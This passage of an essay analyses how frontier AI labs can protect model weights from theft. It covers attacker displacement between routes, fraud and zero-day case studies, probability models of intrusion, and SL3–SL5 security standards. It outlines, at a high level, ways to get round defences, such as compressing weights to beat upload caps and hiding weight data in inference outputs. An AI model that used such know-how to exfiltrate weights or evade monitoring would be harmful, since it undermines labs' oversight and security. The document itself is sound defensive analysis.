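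If raising the attacker's cost by one unit costs the lab one unit, the lab has spent 900 to make the cheapest attack cost 50 more. Spending 80 on the code and 30 on the help desk would have brought all three routes to 180. AI makes code auditing cheaper, so the lab may have wasted little, but the attack would still cost 150 even if the audit were free.

The extra 50 would stop an attacker who values the weights at 120 and would have attacked before the audit, but not one who values them at 10,000.

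### Skills, mistakes and other victims

Attackers don't all face the same costs. The table adds two specialized groups to the example and makes the code route ten times more expensive for everyone.

| Attacker | Code, before and after | Help desk | Poisoned package | Cheapest route before | Cheapest route after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with all the skills | 100, then 1,000 | 150 | 180 | 100 | 150 |
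| Exploit specialists | 100, then 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Phone fraudsters | 900, then 9,000 | 150 | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The audit triples the cost for the exploit specialists, who are bad at everything else, and makes no difference to the phone fraudsters.

Specialists can get around their weaknesses by buying access from one another. According to Google Cloud, an earlier break-in, often by a different group, was the starting point for 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. The median time between the first group getting in and the second taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Such a market brings a specialized group's costs closer to those in the first row.

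Attackers also have to guess how much work each route will take. One who doesn't know about the audit might spend weeks searching for flaws that the lab has already fixed, and every failed attempt gives the lab a chance to notice. Exploit specialists might give up on the lab and attack a company with worse code, which protects the lab but doesn't reduce crime.

### Fraud after chip cards

A chip card creates a new code for each payment in a shop, so it is harder for a thief to copy than a magnetic strip card. The chip doesn't protect online payments, where the buyer types in the card number.

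In the United States, chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion.

In-person card fraud fell from about 12 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 9 cents in 2016, while remote fraud rose from about 15 cents to 19, according to Federal Reserve slides. The overall rate of card fraud hardly changed, according to American Banker's *Noncash payments fraud is on the rise*. Growth in online shopping alone can't explain the rise in remote fraud, because these figures measure fraud per dollar spent.

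The dollar amounts also suggest that displacement was nearly complete. Counterfeiting was the largest category of card fraud in 2015, at $3 billion, so fraud using stolen card numbers was below that. Stolen-number fraud reached $3.46 billion in 2016, a rise of more than $400 million, which is at least roughly as much as counterfeiting fell.

However, card fraud was already growing before chips spread. Between 2012 and 2015, fraud on credit cards more than doubled, to 30.4 million payments a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018). Some of the remote fraud in 2016 would probably have happened anyway. If so, part of the fall in counterfeiting was a real gain. The comparison also covers only one year, when most in-person spending still didn't use a chip, and it can't show whether the same criminals switched to remote fraud.

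### Malware after Microsoft blocked macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade people to turn them on. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that it would block two types, XL4 and VBA, by default. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many using XL4.

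Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as archives and disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Windows marks files from the internet, and Office uses that mark to decide what to block. Containers helped criminals because the mark was applied to the container but not to the document inside it.

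Microsoft later closed this gap, and containers became less common too, according to Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023). Criminals then tried PDFs, OneNote files and web pages that assemble malware on the victim's computer. By then, macros had almost disappeared from the campaign data in Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023). No single method replaced them. Proofpoint describes groups constantly experimenting and copying what worked for others.

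Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* reports that a second security company, Sophos, saw a similar move from Office files to archives and disk images. Microsoft withdrew the VBA block in July 2022 after customers complained, then restored it within weeks, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. The 66% fall ends in June, however, so many criminals seem to have switched before the block was fully in place. A single large group can also distort the counts. XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware had become more active.

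Almost all the criminals stopped using macros, but the figures count campaigns, not infected computers. If the new methods fooled fewer people, or if constant retooling used up criminals' time, the block reduced harm even though the emails kept coming. The switch was also easy, because criminals kept their mailing lists, malware and skill at writing persuasive emails, and changed only the attachment, whereas moving from exploiting software flaws to calling help desks takes different skills.

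### Zero-days after browser hardening

Browser hardening resembles AI code auditing more closely, because it also makes flaws in code harder to exploit. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 26 browser zero-days that attackers had used in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Google attributes the drop to new defences in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and to a shift towards attacks that don't need the victim to click anything, which usually target the code that handles incoming calls or messages. Browser zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 11 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *44% of the zero-days exploited in 2024 were in enterprise solutions* (2025). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that browsers accounted for less than 10% of 90 zero-days in 2025.

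Over the same years, a growing share of zero-days was in products made for businesses, such as firewalls and VPN servers. Cybersecurity Dive gives 37% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, and Charrier and colleagues give 48% for 2025. The first increase came mostly from attackers using fewer zero-days against browsers and phones, rather than from a move to business products. Charrier and colleagues now count 100 zero-days in 2023 and 36 in business products in 2024. At 37%, about 37 of the 2023 zero-days would have been in business products, so the number barely changed. It rose to 43 in 2025.

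Attacks that escape a browser's restricted process provide better evidence of displacement. In the 2025 escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed, attackers exploited flaws specific to the operating system or hardware, and none used a general flaw in the browser's own barrier. One of the flaws was in Qualcomm's graphics software, which browser makers don't write. An attacker who finds a lab's own service too hard to break into might try the open-source library or GPU driver beneath it before targeting the lab's help desk.

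Zero-day counts include only detected attacks. Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Google adds that the count can fall because attackers can succeed with phishing or an old, unpatched flaw instead. It can also rise because better defences force attackers to combine several zero-days where one used to be enough.

According to Charrier and colleagues, the number of zero-days exploited in the wild each year has stayed between 60 and 100. Google's earlier review found only 41 in 2022, so the two counts differ. If attackers were moving elsewhere as code hardened, the total would hold steady while the targets changed, but growth in the number of products to attack could produce the same pattern.

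### What criminologists have measured

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer, mostly in burglary, robbery and other street crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. It concluded that displacement was the exception, and that when it happened, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime.

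Most evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement and for the opposite effect, in which crime falls among nearby places or targets that the measure didn't protect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results.

| What might change | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found that protection spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
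| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The balance in the bottom row depends entirely on the checks of place, though people often cite it to show that displacement is no more common than its opposite, the spread of protection. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and the spread of protection in 17%. A lab cares most about changes of method and target, and only 49 checks covered method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that the percentages are a general guide, because they count any evidence consistent with either effect.

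Later reviews have mostly supported the original conclusion. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) says that offenders giving up and protection spreading beyond the protected targets often have more effect than displacement. Displacement can also be partial. After one project closed off the backs of houses, more burglars came in through the front, but burglary still fell substantially.

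According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which methods they know, and whether other opportunities are nearby. Career criminals are more likely to switch than casual shoplifters, and people who steal for money look for something that pays about as well. Even motivated offenders need time to learn a new method. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had moved to other crimes.

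Attackers who target AI labs are more like career criminals than shoplifters. Distance also matters less to them, because they can phone a help desk from anywhere. So the 22% rate for changes of method is probably too low for AI labs, though nobody knows by how much.

When a lab gets a flaw fixed in an open-source library, everyone who installs the update is also protected. Google found signs that attackers increasingly discover the same flaws, so fixing one attacker's zero-day is more likely to block another's attack.

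### Signs of displacement in 2025 and 2026

The best recent parallel to attackers moving from code to the help desk comes from phishing. Google Cloud says attackers have turned from email phishing to voice phishing as automated controls have improved. This is Google Cloud's explanation of a trend, and it describes attackers who already relied on deception switching to another form of it.

OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that attackers increasingly target shared dependencies and development tools "rather than any single company". It gave no figures, and it had just been caught up in its second poisoned-package incident in six weeks. The claim may well be true, but attackers might choose packages because build systems are badly protected and a worm can spread through them by itself, not because code has become harder to exploit.

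Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models*, published in April 2026, predicts more large-scale compromises of open-source projects. In Unit 42's tests, frontier models were good at finding flaws in source code but only slightly better than publicly available models at finding them in compiled programs. Anthropic's account of finding flaws in closed-source software suggests a bigger improvement. If Unit 42 is right, AI gives attackers a reason to concentrate on open source whether or not labs improve their own code.

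Verizon found that the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose to 31%. This seems to be evidence against attackers moving elsewhere, since the share should have fallen if better code were driving them away. But the data predates the large AI audits of 2026, so attackers had little hardened code to avoid.

Verizon's categories would also hide the most likely kind of displacement. If an attacker gave up on a lab's own code and exploited a flaw in its firewall instead, Verizon would put both kinds of attack in the same category, exploited flaws. A proper test would count attempted break-ins by route at companies that audit their code with AI, before and after they started, and compare them with similar companies that don't. Labs have some of these records but haven't published such a comparison.

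### Criminals who change victims and states that change routes

Organized criminals were involved in 87% of the breaches in Verizon's data and state-backed groups in 15%, with some overlap, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Many criminals pick a flaw first and then look for victims who have it. In 2025, extortionists who claimed a link to the CL0P gang exploited a zero-day in Oracle E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company. Charrier and colleagues date the first use to 9 August or earlier, weeks before Oracle had a patch. The extortionists later emailed their demands to executives at numerous organizations. A company that didn't use the product was not exposed to this campaign, and the extortionists had no obvious reason to phone its help desk instead.

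Hardening one route can therefore work very well against this kind of criminal, even if other routes stay open. It works less well against a gang that wants an AI lab's secrets, because few other victims have anything similar to steal.

A state that wants one lab's weights can't get them from another victim, so when code hardens it has to change routes. The cheapest-route model fits such a state better than it fits most criminals. An attacker in RAND's highest tier could employ experts in every route. The first row of the invented example shows this attacker, whose cost would rise from 100 to 150 if the code were perfect.

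States already favour equipment that their victims can't easily monitor. Just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security products. Google Cloud reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware on such devices went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Some of these intruders, whom Charrier and colleagues link to China, targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. They could search that code for new flaws to use against the companies' customers. A state could therefore prepare an attack on a lab by first stealing source code from the company that makes the lab's firewalls.

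Forcing a state to change its method of attack still has some value, because a new method can take months to prepare and may require sending someone who could be arrested. But the new method can also be worse for the lab. An agency that can't find a flaw in the code might threaten an employee's family, which does more harm and leaves fewer traces in the lab's logs.

Some states might also switch targets, because a government that wants any frontier model can choose among several labs. If the cheapest routes into three labs with comparable models cost 150, 300 and 400, it will steal from the first. The other two labs have protected their own weights, but the government still gets a frontier model.

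## Whether incomplete coverage defeats the defence

An attacker needs only one working route into a lab, so a defender has to close them all. If attackers can also switch routes when one gets harder, fixing the code may only change how they get in. On this view, flawless code does little to protect a lab with a careless help desk.

RAND warns that different kinds of attack can act as independent paths to a lab's model weights, so a lab with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose them through a forgotten, less secure copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's goals, says that "security is fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". RAND also quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that when an attacker is persistent, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". If he is right, fixing individual bugs matters less than reducing the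 number of places to attack.

The argument treats each route as either open or closed. In practice, each has some chance of working, and closing one lowers the total.

### The chance that at least one route works

If an attacker tries n routes with chances of success p₁ to pₙ, and the result on one route doesn't affect the others, the chance of getting in by at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

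An attacker could enter a hypothetical lab by five routes. A flaw in code offers a 20% chance of success, while the help desk, a poisoned package, a supplier's stolen token and a bribed employee each offer a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 35%.

If the lab closes the code route completely, the chance of a break-in nearly halves, but it is still 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

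Displacement reduces the gain, because an attacker who would have spent months looking for flaws can spend them on the other four routes instead. If this raises the chance of success on each from 5% to 8%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28%. Displacement would cancel the whole gain only if the chance on each route doubled, to about 10%. A doubling is more plausible for a state with experts in every route than for a criminal gang that is good at one.

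### From entry to theft

To steal the weights, an intruder on an engineer's laptop still has to gain higher privileges, move to other machines, reach one that holds the weights and transfer the files out. The lab can stop the theft at any of these four steps. If the intruder has an 84% chance of succeeding at each step, the chance of completing all four is only about 50% (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50).

Intruders can exploit flaws in code at these later steps too. A flaw in Linux can give an ordinary user an administrator's powers, and a flaw in runc or NVIDIA's Container Toolkit can let a malicious program escape its container. Fixing such flaws hinders every intruder, including one who got in by phoning the help desk. If sound code lowers an intruder's chance of success at each step from 84% to 71%, the chance of completing all four falls from about 50% to about 25%.

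| | Before the fixes | Code route closed | Code route closed, with displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting in | 35% | 19% | 28% |
| Chance of theft after getting in | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Chance of theft** | **17%** | **5%** | **7%** |
| Chance of theft if the later steps get no harder | 17% | 9% | 14% |

Even with displacement, sound code cuts the risk of theft by more than half in this example. That benefit would disappear only if the chance of theft through each of the four remaining routes rose from 5% to about 26%.

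### What the result depends on

The bottom row of the table shows how much the risk depends on the later steps. If sound code keeps some attackers out but doesn't slow the rest, displacement leaves the risk at 14%, only slightly below 17%.

Verizon's breach data gives some reason to doubt that sound code would halve an intruder's chances, because intruders apparently move through networks mostly with stolen passwords. But in a typical company, intruders rarely need anything else. In a lab that isolates its weights, a password might not be enough, and the intruder would have to break the isolation. It is therefore more believable that sound code would halve an intruder's chances in a lab with strong internal barriers.

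The lab also can't achieve it by auditing only its own code, because Linux, runc and NVIDIA's toolkit all belong to other people.

The example also gives every intruder the same chance of getting the weights out after entry, which is wrong for insiders. Suppose the bribed employee already works with the weights and has a 90% chance of getting them out, however good the code is. Without displacement, the risk after the fixes is then about 8% instead of 5%, and more than half of it comes from the employee.

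Attackers can also use AI for the later steps. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous less because of new exploits than because it now lets criminals and spies carry out whole attacks faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If AI raised an intruder's chance of success after entry from 25% to 40%, the risk with displacement would be about 11%.

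The argument does not depend heavily on the routes being independent. If they tend to succeed together, perhaps because careless managers have neglected all of them, their successes overlap and the attacker's total chance of entry is lower than the formula gives. With complete overlap, and without displacement, the chance is 20% before the fixes and 5% afterwards. If no two routes ever succeed together, it is 40% before and 20% afterwards. Closing the code route at least halves the chance of entry in both cases.

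The number of attempts matters more. If ten attackers each had an independent 17% chance of theft, at least one would succeed about 85% of the time. At 7% each, the figure would still be about 52%. So a lab that faces many capable attackers needs a risk per attempt well below 7%.

### Protecting the weights whichever route an attacker used

Defence in depth means putting several layers of protection in an attacker's way, so that the failure of one doesn't expose everything. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 25% at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and about 0.4% at SL5.

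The layers need to be independent, because shared dependencies help the attacker. If all eight layers trust the same identity provider, one forged token might open several. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the links between a lab's buildings. It requires at least two encryption devices in a row on each link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

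Their standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from frontier labs. It puts model development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Inside that network, the machines that use the weights directly sit in smaller "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed programs can run. An intruder who reached an engineer's workstation would still be outside the enclave.

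People and programs outside the enclave would use the model through a narrow interface, like the hardened ones RAND recommends for researchers. RAND advises that the code behind it offer only simple functions and use as little outside code as possible. At SL4, the part that remains open to attack should be small enough for the lab to review in full.

AI code auditing suits this kind of interface because the lab owns the code and agents can examine a small program repeatedly. A company can't expect to find every flaw in millions of lines, but it has a much better chance with the few programs that stand between the weights and everything else. Auditing those programs is a better answer to the pessimists than trying to close every route, because attackers who arrive by different routes must all pass through them, but it doesn't help against someone who can physically open the server.

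Limits on outgoing data are a further barrier. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who has beaten every other defence undetected still can't get the weights out in a useful time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that the thief can compress the files first. Compressing them to a tenth of their size would cut a 100-day theft to 10 days. The paper still rates upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences, but a lab should set them for the compressed size.

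A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than what legitimately has to leave. To reduce the amount that leaves, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. They accept that enclaves in different cities couldn't exchange large files over a network, so staff would have to carry them on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

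Detection can catch a thief who stays under the cap. A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check for this. Hidden data makes the answers differ from what the model would have produced, and because a model generates text by a known process, a second system can look for the difference.

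Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic of this kind, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the system would work against a skilled thief.

Limits on outgoing data do not prevent sabotage, because a lab needs large amounts of outside data to train a model, and that data can contain malicious material. Thiergart and colleagues want the lab to hold incoming data in a separate area for automated checks and human review, but they consider reliably detecting malicious material an unsolved research problem.

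### What labs say about their own security

In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic looks forward to a time when important code is far better hardened and hacking is far less common, though it admits there are many obstacles. In the meantime, it recommends basic controls, such as multifactor authentication and detailed logs, because they work even when a patch arrives late. So even a company this optimistic about fixing code doesn't treat it as a complete defence.

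The labs' published standards are well below SL5. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company plans to handle severe risks from its models. According to a review of the April version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The reviewer also notes that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

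On Anthropic's own scale, its most capable models had ASL-3 protections in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible to implement. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, and adds that the company can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

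Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Recommending SL4 for the industry does not imply that Anthropic has reached it.

OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards for models with critical capabilities even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that the details of such safeguards are vague or missing.

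Outside estimates of lab security don't quite agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that labs can reasonably achieve SL3 within about a year, which suggests that some hadn't reached it by July 2026. Neither estimate comes from a published inspection of a lab. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

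*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 forum post, reports that the big labs had begun to say their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. The labs also said their security would keep extremists from stealing the weights. The post questions these claims because some of the companies weren't even claiming to be secure against hacker groups.

### How soon a lab could reach SL5

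Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. A company can't run its own counterintelligence service, and it has little commercial reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits the public. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that this interest had influenced the paper.

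The SL5 Task Force is more ambitious. By 2028 or 2029, it wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard lists Gekker in the acknowledgements, so the two dates probably differ more because one is a goal and the other a forecast than because Gekker and the task force disagree.

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues also say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign agency's recruits, or whether long-distance links can withstand a state's attacks even with two encryption devices. They add that today's AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, which take years to develop. A lab therefore has to persuade chip makers to include them well before it needs them.

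Anthropic has tested part of this. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and tested how much the restrictions slowed people's work. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The project didn't focus on matching physical security, so it is better evidence of whether staff could work this way than of whether a state could break in.

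AI code auditing could make SL5 easier to reach in one respect. RAND's version of SL5 requires software that the lab has written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. A lab would have to replace hundreds of open-source tools, and new tools often have flaws that years of public use would have exposed. With capable models, the lab could write replacements faster and audit them before use, though it would still have to maintain them all.

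Timing is the sceptics' best argument. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues say that approaching that point is a main reason for a lab to have SL5. If Anthropic's timetable and the one for SL5 are both right, the weights most worth stealing will exist before the defences designed to protect them.

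Some sceptics doubt that SL4 would be enough in the meantime. A reader commenting on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, objects to a plan to defend against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. The reader argues that the plan would stop a state's routine operations, but that weights this valuable would attract its top-priority ones.

Nobody can be sure what SL5 would achieve either. Some experts RAND consulted thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

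### Criminals, ordinary state operations and top priorities

**Criminals.** Incomplete coverage doesn't defeat the defence against most criminals, who can usually find an easier victim. A lab that fixes its code, uses hardware login keys and limits outgoing data would make itself a poor target for most gangs. Insiders are the exception in this tier, and the lab has to rely mainly on restricted access and two-person control against them.

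Code auditing alone is unlikely to stop an ordinary operation by a state intelligence agency. RAND credits the most capable countries with more than 100 such operations a year, so a lab should expect repeated attempts by attackers who can change routes. Some of them will probably get in. Whether they steal the weights depends on isolation, narrow interfaces and hardware limits on outgoing data, all of which auditing strengthens. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could pay for this level of protection themselves and have it before the end of the decade.

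For now, incomplete coverage does defeat the defence against a state that has made stealing one lab's weights a top priority. Such a state can target the code, suppliers, building and staff at the same time for years, and no lab has shown that it could withstand this. Secure code may still reduce the number of governments that can steal the weights, say from ten to two. It may also delay a theft, for example from one year to three, so that the stolen model is already out of date.
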